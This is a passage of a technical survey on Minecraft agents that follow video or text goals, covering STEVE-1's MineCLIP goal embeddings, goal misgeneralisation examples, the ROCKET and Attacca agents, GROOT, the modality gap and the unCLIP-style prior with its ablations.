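The policy also receives only the clip's MineCLIP vector. If MineCLIP gives nearly the same vector to someone punching a cow and someone punching a sheep, more gameplay won't teach the policy the difference. But if the vector leaves out the terrain and the light, "reproduce this view" is a fairly harmless instruction, because the policy can't aim for details it doesn't receive. STEVE-1 therefore depends on MineCLIP to keep what users care about and drop the rest. MineCLIP learned what to keep from players' narration, which is a reasonable guide to what people find worth mentioning but wasn't designed for setting goals.

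### Where STEVE-1 picks the wrong reading

Lifshitz and colleagues say overgeneralising is one of STEVE-1's most common mistakes. They write that, when given the cow clip, the agent "may simply run to the nearest animal and punch that animal instead". They don't report how often this happens, and none of their 11 short tasks involves an animal, so the claim is an impression from watching the agent play.

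When a goal clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. A person would probably take such a clip as a request to break the block. In the recordings, however, a clip that ends with the block intact can only follow if the player hasn't broken it yet. Breaking the block makes the clip less likely, so by the Bayes identity from the previous section, the policy should avoid breaking it. The agent behaved correctly by the standard of its training loss, but the clip was a poor way to express what the user wanted.

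Clips like this are common because a block breaks only after many steps of hitting. A log takes 60 steps, and 16 frames cover about a quarter of that. Many of the clips that Lifshitz and colleagues found by automatic search had this problem, so they took each clip from 8 steps later. They report that this makes the agent much more likely to follow through. But the shift can only bring the break into view if the block was within 8 steps (0.4 seconds) of breaking. That would be true of about one in eight clips that end at random points while a player chops a log.

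Incidental details of a clip can also become part of the goal. The clip that Lifshitz and colleagues used to request a tower happened to show one made of logs. After enough training, the agent sometimes collected logs and built a small tower from them. This was useful because the agent needed some material to build with, but a user who wanted a dirt tower could not have marked the logs as irrelevant.

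To check whether STEVE-1 confused tasks, the researchers scored the episodes from each of the 11 goal clips against all 11 goals. An agent that tells the goals apart should do best on each one when given that goal. Measured by MineCLIP distance, STEVE-1 did so with two exceptions: it confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. When the researchers judged the same videos by eye, they found three exceptions: the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Only the last of these also appeared in the MineCLIP results.

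The apparent confusion between the digging and dirt goals may come from the scoring. Digging a hole in a meadow produces dirt, so the two goals call for largely the same behaviour, and the MineCLIP score depends on how close the embeddings of the two goal clips are. This confusion isn't among the exceptions in the human-checked results, but the judges may have counted the same episodes as successes at both tasks. Swimming and going underwater caused trouble by both measures, so that confusion is more likely to be real, though 10 episodes per goal are too few to be sure.

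### Goal misgeneralisation

Lifshitz and colleagues relate the cow mistake to goal misgeneralisation, a term they take from a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Citing both papers, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines it as a policy's behaviour in a new situation when it "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". In capability misgeneralisation, by contrast, the policy is incompetent in the new situation.

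Langosco and colleagues define the term for agents trained on a reward $R$, which they call the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of this reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward $R'$, its behavioural objective. To say what "acts capably" means, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

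$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability of the trajectory if something were pursuing a reward, averaged over possible rewards. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability if it came from an arbitrary policy $d$ with no aim. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or policy. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

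Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Throughout training, reaching the coin and going right had required the same actions.

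A second experiment more closely resembles the cow example. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, just as few of STEVE-1's recordings may determine whether the goal is a cow specifically or any animal.

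STEVE-1 has no reward, so applying the definition means replacing $R$ with what the user meant by the clip. Running up to a sheep and punching it is then a plausible case of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently pursues the wrong target. But the definition assumes that training gave the agent the intended goal. If MineCLIP's vector doesn't record the species, the agent never received the instruction to hit a cow. The agent might also be unable to tell a distant cow from a distant sheep in a frame of 128 by 128 pixels, which would be a failure of capability. Lifshitz and colleagues don't separate these explanations. One could separate them by checking whether the vectors for the two animals differ, and then placing both animals close to the agent.

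The half-broken block is weak evidence because the agent followed the goal it received, as training had defined it, and the mistake was in the choice of clip. The confusion between digging and dirt is also weak evidence if digging is an ordinary way to get dirt.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that measures which usually improve generalisation can be useless or harmful when the policy has learned the wrong goal, because they help it pursue that goal more competently. For example, if STEVE-1 is heading for the wrong animal, better steering and path-finding would help it reach that animal sooner.

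#### The case for loose goals

Lifshitz and colleagues partly defend the tendency. An agent often receives a clip from a world with different blocks and animals, and if there is no cow, hitting a sheep may be the closest thing it can do. They believe this flexibility comes from MineCLIP and makes clips usable as instructions, but they accept that it does harm when the exact task is possible.

A user would want the agent to substitute a sheep only if it can't find a cow, but a goal embedding doesn't separately mark which details are essential. The policy would have to learn that order of preference from recordings. Relabelling turns whatever the player ended up with into the goal, so no relabelled example can show a player settling for a substitute.

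They also observed that such mistakes became less frequent with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree to get a log, a version of the agent trained on less data often looked into the air and punched nothing. With more data, the agent first walked to a tree. The earlier version reproduced the posture in the clip but missed the tree, which could equally be a failure of capability rather than a misinterpretation of the clip. The researchers did not measure this trend and left that to later work.

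The CoinRun results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. The game generates its levels procedurally, so they were already varied, but the agent still learned to run to the right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. The equivalent for STEVE-1 would be recordings of players who walk past a sheep to reach a cow. A month of gameplay contains some of these, and a larger random sample would contain more, but they wouldn't make up a larger share of the data.

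*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives theoretical support for this. Training that approximately maximises average reward can leave a wrong goal in place, because the rare situations that expose it hardly affect the average. In theory, this can't happen when training minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. In experiments on small grid worlds, methods designed to minimise that shortfall were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. The cloning loss is also an average, which is why the penalty for ignoring the species was so small. STEVE-1's training uses a fixed set of recordings, so it can't generate new situations that expose a wrong goal, but it could give more weight to those already recorded.

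### Marking the target with a mask

If a clip doesn't make clear what the target is, the user could point at it. A group at Peking University built two Minecraft agents on this idea. The first, *ROCKET-1* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), receives each frame with a mask (an extra layer that marks the pixels of the target object) and a code for the type of interaction, such as mining or using.

The training masks come from a different form of hindsight relabelling. OpenAI's contractor recordings include a log of events, such as a player mining a block or killing an animal. The object involved is usually in the centre of the screen just before the event. The researchers marked whatever was there and ran SAM-2, Meta's model for tracking objects in video, backwards through the earlier frames. The object the player eventually used thus becomes the goal for the frames leading up to the event. The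 labels still require no human work, and they leave out background such as the sky and the grass.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks in which the object's location matters, with 32 trials each. In one of the two hunting tasks, the agent has to kill a sheep in the right-hand pen, and killing one in the left-hand pen counts as failure. STEVE-1, given written instructions, succeeded in 0% and 6% of trials on the hunting tasks and averaged 19% over all 12 tasks. VPT, given no goal, succeeded in 13% and 16% of trials on the hunting tasks. ROCKET-1 averaged 95% over all 12 when a person marked the target and 82% when the target was marked by Molmo, a model that points at objects named in words.

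Some of this gap comes from the instructions each agent received. STEVE-1 receives "the sheep on the right" as text encoded by MineCLIP, whereas ROCKET-1 has that sheep highlighted on its screen. The researchers tested STEVE-1 only with text, not clips. But the comparison shows that the low-level skills in the contractor recordings are enough for these tasks when the instruction clearly identifies the object to act on.

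ROCKET-1 needs a mask that follows the target as the agent's view changes. When Molmo marked the target every 30 frames with no tracking in between, ROCKET-1's success rates on two test tasks fell to 0% and 3%. ROCKET-1 also can't be directed to a target it hasn't yet seen, because there is nothing to mark.

*ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a continuous mask. The user marks the object in a single picture, which may show the scene from another angle, and the agent has to find the object from where it stands. In training, the picture is any frame that shows the object, taken from the same stretch of play. Cloning alone was inadequate for this, averaging 65% success on three tasks. The researchers therefore trained the network to predict, along with the action, whether the object is currently visible and where its centre is on the screen. Adding the first prediction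 raised the average to 71%, and adding both raised it to 94%.

### Reproducing the view

Cai and colleagues note that goal images tend to specify too much, which makes policies sensitive to lighting and background. They present ROCKET-2 as robust to this and give two examples with pictures from other worlds. In the first, the agent was in a forest and received a picture of bridge-building in a savanna. It stacked blocks under itself and then built outwards, but didn't complete a proper bridge. In the second, it received an aerial picture of a house and found a similar house.

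Seo and Yoon (2026), in *Attacca*, put numbers on the question and came to a less favourable answer. They gave ROCKET-2 goal pictures of three kinds, all with the target masked. One kind came from the agent's own world and showed the target from close by. Another also came from that world, but from far away. The third showed the same type of target in a different world. Each figure combines 100 episodes from two scenarios:

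| Goal picture | ROCKET-2 | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Same world, close to the target | 75% | 89% |
| Same world, far from the target | 24% | 89% |
| Different world | 30% | 81% |

Attacca is their own agent. It starts from ROCKET-2's weights, and they trained both further on the same new demonstrations.

If an agent goes to the masked object, the position from which the picture was taken should matter little. If it instead tries to make its screen match the picture, it will succeed with a close picture, because matching it puts the target within reach, and fail with a distant one. Seo and Yoon infer that ROCKET-2 reproduces the goal view instead of pursuing the target. The first table in this section marked this reading as impossible to rule out, and ROCKET-2's training goals, like STEVE-1's, come from the recording being imitated.

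A distant target is also smaller in the picture, so it might just be harder to recognise. Attacca scored 89% with the same pictures, which shows that they contain enough information, although Attacca had extra training in locating targets. One ROCKET-2 episode with a distant picture of diamond ore is better evidence against this explanation. ROCKET-2 located the ore correctly at step 107 and had almost reached it by step 194. It then backed away, and by step 299 it had settled where its view matched the picture. Poor recognition wouldn't explain why it backed away from ore it had already located. Seo and Yoon describe the same pattern in an episode with an oak log. These are individual episodes, and Seo and Yoon say only that the results suggest their conclusion. Counting how many failed episodes end at the goal view would test it properly.

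When the picture came from another world, ROCKET-2 had no matching place to retreat to and failed differently. It again recognised the diamond ore at first, but then lost track of it and walked past. It seems to rely on landmarks shared between the picture and its surroundings. Most of the difficulty came after the agent had found the target. In a longer task that included mining diamonds, the ore came into view in 27 of the 28 episodes that reached this stage, but ROCKET-2 finished the stage in only 4 of them. Attacca finished it in 39 of 42.

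Attacca's main change is to take the goal picture from another world. For every demonstration, training draws a picture of the same type of target from a different demonstration:

$$w(g) \neq w(\tau), \qquad y(g) = y(\tau),$$

where $w$ is the world and $y$ the type of target, such as oak log or cow, of the picture $g$ and the demonstration $\tau$. The player in the demonstration never reaches the view in the picture, so a policy that tried to reproduce it would predict the player's actions badly. The only thing that the picture and the demonstration reliably share is the type of target. In the terms of the CoinRun experiment, the coin is now somewhere else in every level.

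The agent also learns to predict which parts of its current view show the target, and whether it is searching, approaching or interacting. With so many changes at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the other-world pictures. One ablation helps a little, testing a version that predicts the target's location but neither uses this prediction when acting nor distinguishes the three phases. Its success rates on three long tasks were 50%, 12% and 18%, compared with 8%, 6% and 4% for ROCKET-2. Most of the advantage on the first and third tasks therefore remains without the two omitted parts, so its likely sources are the other-world pictures and the training in locating targets.

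#### Does this apply to STEVE-1?

Seo and Yoon showed view-copying in ROCKET-2 but didn't test STEVE-1 for it. ROCKET-2 receives the goal picture itself, divided into 196 patches, so it can compare individual landmarks with its surroundings. STEVE-1 receives a single MineCLIP vector, which probably contains little about where a particular hill is. In Lifshitz and colleagues' tests, the goal clips came from recorded gameplay and STEVE-1 played in other worlds. It still collected wood, dirt and seeds, which an agent that could only return to a particular place could not have done.

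STEVE-1 may still copy a view in a looser sense. If it leaves a block intact because the clip ended with the block intact, it is reproducing the picture at the expense of the task. Researchers could test this by adapting Seo and Yoon's comparison, giving STEVE-1 clips of the same activity filmed at different distances.

They did test whether STEVE-1 could find and act on a specified target. They trained it further on their demonstrations, using STEVE-1's own training method, and then gave it three tasks: mining a block, hunting an animal, and placing a block on a given surface. In each task, the target starts out of view among other objects. An episode counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without acting on the wrong type of object. The figures in brackets are the average share of the agent's interactions that involved the right type. Each row covers 200 episodes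 per task.

| Agent and form of goal | Mine | Hunt | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1, text | 0.5% (9.1%) | 5.5% (18.0%) | 0% (4.2%) |
| STEVE-1, 16-frame clip | 2.0% (21.0%) | 4.0% (15.8%) | 0% (0%) |
| ROCKET-2, picture from another world | 23.5% (73.9%) | 18.5% (55.8%) | 22.5% (56.7%) |
| Attacca, picture from another world | 39.0% (77.8%) | 47.5% (72.5%) | 47.0% (57.9%) |

STEVE-1 succeeded only with target types that appeared in the demonstrations, and never with the three held-out types in each task. The shares in brackets are the closest measure of the cow mistake. When STEVE-1 hunted, fewer than one in five of its interactions involved the right animal, whether the goal was a sentence or a clip.

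These tasks are especially hard for STEVE-1 because they penalise any contact with the wrong object and require a search, whereas its training goals lie at most ten seconds ahead. The further training also used far less data than the 54 million frames used to train the original agent. STEVE-1 was more competitive at a more familiar activity, mining an oak log, which is the opening stage of one long task. With a clip as the goal, it succeeded in 58% of 50 episodes, compared with 56% for ROCKET-2 and 84% for Attacca. It completed the next stage, mining diamond ore, in only one of the 50. A short clip seems adequate for requesting a common activity whose target is abundant, but poor for specifying a particular kind of object.

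### Learning what a clip means along with the policy

STEVE-1 takes its goal space ready-made from MineCLIP. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, let the goal space develop during training instead. One network, the encoder, watches a stretch of gameplay and condenses it into a goal $g$, and the policy has to reproduce the player's actions in that stretch given $g$. Leaving out the averaging over recordings, the loss has two parts:

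$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{BC}} \sum_t -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, g) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{KL}} \sum_{\tau} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(g \mid s_{0:T}) \,\|\, p(g \mid s_{0:\tau})\big).$$

The first part is the usual cloning loss. The second compares the goal that the encoder infers from the whole stretch, $q$, with the one that a second encoder, $p$, infers from only the frames up to moment $\tau$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Adding information to the goal that can't be inferred from those frames increases the loss, so training favours including only what helps predict the player's actions. When a player holding an axe reaches a tree, the goal has to encode whether the player will chop it or walk past. The colour of the sky doesn't help predict the actions, so it should drop out of the goal.

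This approach has a principled basis for choosing which details of a clip should count, which is whether they affect what players do. The goal can also describe how to do something, because it summarises the whole stretch and not just its end. Cai and colleagues asked ten players to compare videos of different agents on 30 tasks, using reference clips from a different type of landscape. GROOT was rated 150 points above STEVE-1, the best earlier agent, a gap that corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons. It did particularly well at building and tool use, including a task to dig three blocks down and fill one back in, where the final image doesn't show most of the work. STEVE-1 with goal clips was still better at crafting.

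However, the penalty can't distinguish between readings of a clip that fit the recordings about equally well. If the cow is nearly always the nearest animal, a goal that means "nearest animal" predicts players' actions almost as well and incurs a smaller penalty. *GROOT* acknowledges that a video can be ambiguous, and *ROCKET-1*, from the same group, later warned that the policy's interpretation of a reference video may differ from a person's. GROOT averaged 9% on the 12 tasks with specified locations, below STEVE-1's 19%. In Seo and Yoon's tests, GROOT achieved 1% at mining, 4% at hunting and 0% at placing. A successor, GROOT-2, adds some labelled examples to tie the goals to human descriptions.

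### What the repairs cost in labels

Training STEVE-1's policy requires recorded key presses and mouse movements, as well as a trained MineCLIP, but no one has to label anything in the gameplay. The repairs differ in how much hand labelling they require.

| Agent | Form of goal | Further labels for training | Source of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | Reference video | None | — |
| ROCKET-1, ROCKET-2 | Masked object and type of interaction | A mask for each frame, and the type of interaction | Event log and SAM-2, automatically |
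| Attacca | Masked picture from another world and type of interaction | The same, plus the type of target and the phase of the task | 1,160 purpose-made demonstrations and the game's renderer |

GROOT doesn't even need recorded keys, because an inverse dynamics model like VPT's can infer them from video. The ROCKET agents' labels are easy to produce for the contractor recordings, but they depend on an event log, which web video doesn't have. Cai and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could detect the events instead.

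Automatic masks also contain errors. Seo and Yoon show frames in which the tracking marked the tool in the player's hand as coal ore or extended the mask over the player's arm. Another frame was labelled as having no visible target even though diamond ore filled the screen. They obtained exact masks from the game's renderer, which calculates where every object appears on the screen, but this works only for play recorded with access to the renderer.

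The demonstrations total only about four hours at 20 frames a second. But each player had to find an assigned type of target and interact only with that, so every recording effectively came with an instruction label. Pairing a recording with a picture from another world requires a label like this to establish that both show the same kind of thing.

A compromise may be possible without commissioning new play. Where the event logs of the contractor recordings show "mined oak log" in two worlds, a clip from one could serve as the goal for the other. For web video, MineCLIP could find similar clips in other worlds, but the goals would then depend on its measure of similarity. If its embeddings don't separate cows from sheep, the policy would learn from goals that mix the two.

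## Turning text into a goal

During training, every goal the STEVE-1 policy receives is the MineCLIP vector of a video clip. When a user types "chop a tree" instead, MineCLIP can turn the sentence into a vector in the same space. Giving the policy that vector is not enough, because MineCLIP learned to match sentences with clips by comparison, so a sentence's vector can be the best match for a clip's vector and still be far from it.

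In the background section's example of one clip and three sentences, the right sentence got a probability of about 0.94. If all three similarities drop by 0.3, that probability does not change, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. MineCLIP can therefore match sentences to clips just as well when the sentence embeddings as a group are far from the clip embeddings.

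The policy, however, depends on where the vector lies. It multiplies the goal by a matrix $W_\theta$ and adds the result to the features of every frame. If a sentence's vector equals a suitable clip's vector plus some offset $d$, then

$$W_\theta z_{\text{text}} + b_\theta = W_\theta z_{\text{clip}} + b_\theta + W_\theta d.$$

The extra term $W_\theta d$ never occurred in training, so nothing determines how the policy will react to it.

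### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions of their shared space. They called this separation the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the two averages:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $y_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the difference had a length of 0.82. They found similar gaps in models that match text with video or with medical images. MineCLIP came out later the same year. It starts from CLIP's weights and trains with the same kind of loss, so it very likely has a gap as well.

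#### Disputed causes

Liang and colleagues explain that an untrained network squeezes all its outputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, for example, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP has separate networks for images and text, each with its own random starting weights, so it begins with two cones pointing in different directions.

Training then keeps the image and text vectors apart. When the researchers trained CLIP from scratch on captioned photographs, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In another run, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

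The temperature in the loss affects how strongly training keeps the gap open. Moving the image and text vectors towards each other increased the loss at CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01 but reduced it at higher temperatures. Mismatched pairs, in which an image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own, also seem to matter. In a small simulation, closing the gap no longer increased the loss once the researchers removed such pairs. If the same holds for MineCLIP, its training data should encourage a gap, because players often talk about something other than what is on the screen.

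Later work disputes this account. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed the suspected causes, including the separate starting cones, and still ended with a gap. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, such as too little training and captions that omit much of what the image shows. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the field still lacks a mechanistic explanation.

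The proposal about missing information bears most directly on STEVE-1. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) compared how similar two pictures are with how similar their captions are. One pair of photographs had captions about a small bird on a branch. The captions had a similarity of 0.97, but the pictures had a similarity of −0.06. The two similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of the pairs. CLIP's two encoders, which were trained together, agreed only slightly better than an image model and a text model trained separately. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that bigger models won't remove the mismatch, because a caption such as "green" doesn't specify the exact shade.

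The instruction "chop a tree" leaves out whether the tree is an oak or a birch, and whether it stands on the left or the right. Adding a constant to every text vector could close the gap as Liang and colleagues define it, which is an offset between two averages, but it wouldn't restore these missing details.

#### When the gap does harm

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) examined five image-text models from the CLIP and SigLIP families on a range of datasets. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. An embedding's coordinate along this direction was enough to separate images from text perfectly.

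They then removed the gap in several ways and measured the effect on different tasks. Subtracting each group's average, then rescaling the vectors to length 1, raised image classification accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. It also improved searches that rank images and text in the same list. But when they deleted the main direction and rescaled the vectors, the model got much worse at ordinary retrieval, which means ranking images for a sentence or sentences for an image. The average share of correct matches found fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Deleting the direction without rescaling still lowered it by 0.07.

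STEVE-1 uses MineCLIP's text vectors in two ways, and these results have different implications for each. It uses them to search recorded gameplay for clips that match a sentence. The gap does no obvious harm to this search, and removing it could make the results worse. STEVE-1 also uses text vectors to tell the policy what to do. All the clip vectors in the policy's training probably have similar coordinates along the main direction, so training hardly constrains how the policy responds to a text vector, which lies on the other side of the gap.

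A simple remedy would be to add $\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}}$ to the sentence's vector before giving it to the policy. Lifshitz and colleagues' ablations don't include this baseline, so it's unclear how much of the prior's benefit a constant shift could provide. Further training could also remove the gap, as *CAFe* (2025) reports it did for another vision-language model. For STEVE-1, though, changing MineCLIP's video encoder would change every goal embedding and require retraining the policy.

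### The two stages of unCLIP

Lifshitz and colleagues took their solution from image generation. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, the method behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It uses two models, a prior and a decoder. The prior takes a caption $y$ and produces a CLIP image vector $z_i$ like that of a matching picture. The decoder then turns this vector into a picture $x$. The decoder trains on vectors of real images, and the prior lets it work from captions by supplying vectors of the same kind.

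To test whether the prior helped, Ramesh and colleagues compared three ways of generating images. They used Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when a set of generated images is closer to real ones. Giving the decoder the caption's text vector in place of an image vector scored 16.55. A decoder trained on text vectors scored 9.16, and the prior and decoder together scored 7.99.

The first of these scores is the closest available measure of what happens when a text vector is used in place of an image vector without being converted first. The images were clearly worse than the prior's, but Ramesh and colleagues still call the results reasonable. The prior had a smaller advantage over a decoder trained on text vectors. People preferred the prior's images 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% of the time for matching the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The prior was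 therefore at most slightly better at matching the caption.

STEVE-1 uses a prior mainly because labels are scarce. Ramesh and colleagues could train a decoder on text because every image in their data had a caption, but hardly any of Lifshitz and colleagues' gameplay has instruction labels. Only the prior, a small model, has to learn from pairs of text and video, so the policy can learn from all the gameplay.

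#### The independence assumption

The two-stage split of image generation is exact. Since an image determines its own CLIP vector, the probability of the image is also the probability of the image together with its vector, and the chain rule gives

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x, z_i \mid y) = P(z_i \mid y)\,P(x \mid z_i, y).$$

The caption $y$ appears in both factors, so the decoder may look at it as well as at the vector. Lifshitz and colleagues write the corresponding equation for a trajectory $\tau$, an instruction $y$ and a goal embedding $z$ as

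$$p(\tau \mid y) = p(\tau, z \mid y) = p(z \mid y)\,p(\tau \mid z).$$

Here the instruction is missing from the last factor. The equation holds only if

$$p(\tau \mid z, y) = p(\tau \mid z),$$

which means that once the goal embedding is known, the instruction has nothing to add about how to play.

The goal embedding loses any part of an instruction that the last 16 frames of a recording don't show. Suppose 100 recordings end with a player swimming in a lake. In 80 of them the player walked over a hill to get there, and in 20 the player went through a cave. A user asks the agent to go through the cave and then swim. If the goal embedding describes only the swimming, the policy goes through the cave 20% of the time, the same as if the user had asked only for a swim.

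Because the policy does not need the instruction $y$, it can train on gameplay without instruction labels. In image generation, leaving out the caption might do little harm. Ramesh and colleagues gave their decoder the caption, hoping it would pick up things CLIP misses, such as which colour belongs to which object, but found that this helped little. However, a picture's CLIP vector summarises the whole picture, while STEVE-1's goal embedding summarises only the end of a trajectory, so the assumption matters more in STEVE-1.

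The equation also leaves out the agent's situation when the user gives the instruction. The prior does not take the agent's screen as input, so it draws from the same range of goals for "chop a tree" whether the agent is in a forest or a desert.

### STEVE-1's prior

Many clips fit the same sentence, so the prior has to produce a range of possible vectors. A network trained to predict a single vector by minimising squared error would output their average. If clips of chopping an oak had the vector (1, 0) and clips of chopping a birch had (0, 1), it would output (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither.

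Lifshitz and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder. It consists of two small networks, each with two layers of 512 units, and a list $c$ of 512 numbers that stands for whatever the sentence leaves open. In training, the encoder sees both the sentence's vector $z_y$ and the matching clip's vector $z$, and outputs a normal distribution over $c$. The decoder receives a draw from this distribution together with $z_y$, and has to reconstruct $z$. In standard notation, the loss is

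$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,\,z_y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q_\phi(c \mid z, z_y)}\big[-\log p_\phi(z \mid c, z_y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(c \mid z, z_y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\Big],$$

with $\beta = 0.001$. The first term is small when the decoder reconstructs the clip's vector well. The second grows as the encoder's distribution over $c$ moves away from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, a standard normal distribution in each of the 512 numbers.

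The paper's notation is looser. It writes the encoder as $q_\phi(z \mid z_y)$ and then draws $c$ from it. Taken literally, that expression would be a distribution over goal embeddings from a network whose only input is the sentence. The printed loss also omits $\beta$, whose value appears in the list of training settings.

To use the prior, one needs only the decoder:

1. MineCLIP's text encoder turns the instruction into $z_y$.
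2. The program draws 512 random numbers $c$ from the standard normal distribution.
3. The decoder turns $c$ and $z_y$ into a goal embedding, which the policy then follows.

Sampling $c$ again gives a different goal for the same sentence, so two episodes with the same instruction can start with different goals.

The weight $\beta$ limits how much information about the clip the encoder puts into $c$. If it is too high, $c$ holds hardly anything, and the decoder produces an average clip for each sentence. If it is too low, $c$ can hold nearly everything, so the decoder can reconstruct the clip with little use of the sentence. The random $c$ drawn during play may then also be unlike any the decoder was trained on. With a weight of 0.001, a divergence of 10 adds 0.01 to the loss, which may or may not be a light penalty, depending on the scale of the reconstruction term.

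The prior in unCLIP received both the caption's words and CLIP's embedding of them. It also drew two candidate image vectors and kept the one closer to the text. STEVE-1's prior receives only MineCLIP's embedding of the sentence, so if MineCLIP gives nearly the same vector to "place dirt" and "dig dirt", the prior can't distinguish them. Relying on MineCLIP is still sensible with so few labels, because a network wouldn't learn much English from a few thousand short sentences.

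### Where the training pairs come from

The prior learns from sentences paired with 16-frame clips. People wrote 2,000 of these sentences, using a web app that showed them clips from random points in the gameplay, and they phrased each description as an instruction. The labelled clips total 27 minutes, or 0.06% of the gameplay data. Since each clip lasts less than a second, the labels can only describe what a player is doing at that moment, such as digging or looking at the sky.

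Lifshitz and colleagues then had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, write 8,000 more instructions. For each of the 10,000 instructions, a program searched part of the gameplay for the five clips whose MineCLIP vectors were closest to the instruction's vector. This produced 50,000 more pairs. Because of the problem with half-broken blocks, the program paired the instruction with a clip that starts 8 steps after the matched clip and shares only half its frames.

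The paper gives the number of episodes the program searched as 1,000 in its description of the method, but as 2,000 in its list of settings. These are about a tenth and a fifth of the 10,121 episodes in the data. The difference matters mostly for rare activities. If players seldom shear sheep, searching twice as many episodes gives the program a better chance of finding five clips that show it.

About 96% of the final pairs come from this search, so they inherit MineCLIP's mistakes. If MineCLIP places clips of sheep as close to "hit a cow" as clips of cows, the search will pair that sentence with sheep, and the prior will learn to produce a sheep goal for it. The search also returns five clips for every sentence, however poor the match. When gpt-3.5-turbo writes an instruction for something that no player did in the searched episodes, the prior is still trained on five wrong examples of it.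 A person looked at the clip only for the 2,000 hand-labelled pairs.

Searching with MineCLIP pairs each text with the embedding of a real clip, so even a bad match teaches the prior which region of the embedding space clips occupy. That may be enough for the prior to move from text embeddings to clip embeddings. Predicting the right embedding within that region depends on the quality of the matches.

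### Ablations of the prior

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the prior against using text vectors directly. They trained three policies for 100 million frames each, with at most 50 steps between goals:

| Goals during training | Goal during play |
|---|---|
| Text vectors where the data had a label, otherwise no goal | The sentence's text vector |
| Text vectors for most labelled segments, clip vectors for the rest | The sentence's text vector |
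| Clip vectors only | The sentence's text vector, converted by the prior |

They report that the version with the prior can outperform both of the others. But text vectors made up only about 2% of the data, even with the automatically found pairs, so the policy in the top row trained almost entirely without goals. Its weakness could come from having too few labels. The middle row is closer to a test of the modality gap, because that policy learned mainly from clips and then had to follow text, although it had seen some text vectors in training. Ramesh and colleagues tested the gap more directly with images, but none of these three versions gives an unconverted text vector to a policy trained only on clips. The experiment supports the prior as the better use of a small number of labels, but it doesn't measure how much the gap hurts performance.

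Another ablation kept the policy fixed and compared a prior trained on the 2,000 hand-labelled pairs with one trained on all 52,000. The researchers tuned the guidance strength separately for each. The extra pairs brought no clear improvement overall. With them, the agent collected more dirt and seeds but slightly fewer logs, and travelled a slightly shorter distance. One likely reason is that the automatic pairs are noisier. Another is that dirt, seeds, logs and exploration are all common in the gameplay, so 2,000 random clips may already cover them well. Extra pairs would be more useful for unusual requests, which this comparison didn't include.

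#### Removing "dirt" and "dig"

Lifshitz and colleagues tested whether the prior could handle instructions unlike those in its training data. They removed every sentence containing "dirt" or "dig" from that data, about 10% of the total, and retrained the prior. The agent still dug holes and collected dirt when asked. Performance fell slightly on all tasks, which they attribute to the smaller training set. They conclude that STEVE-1 can generalise to unseen text instructions.

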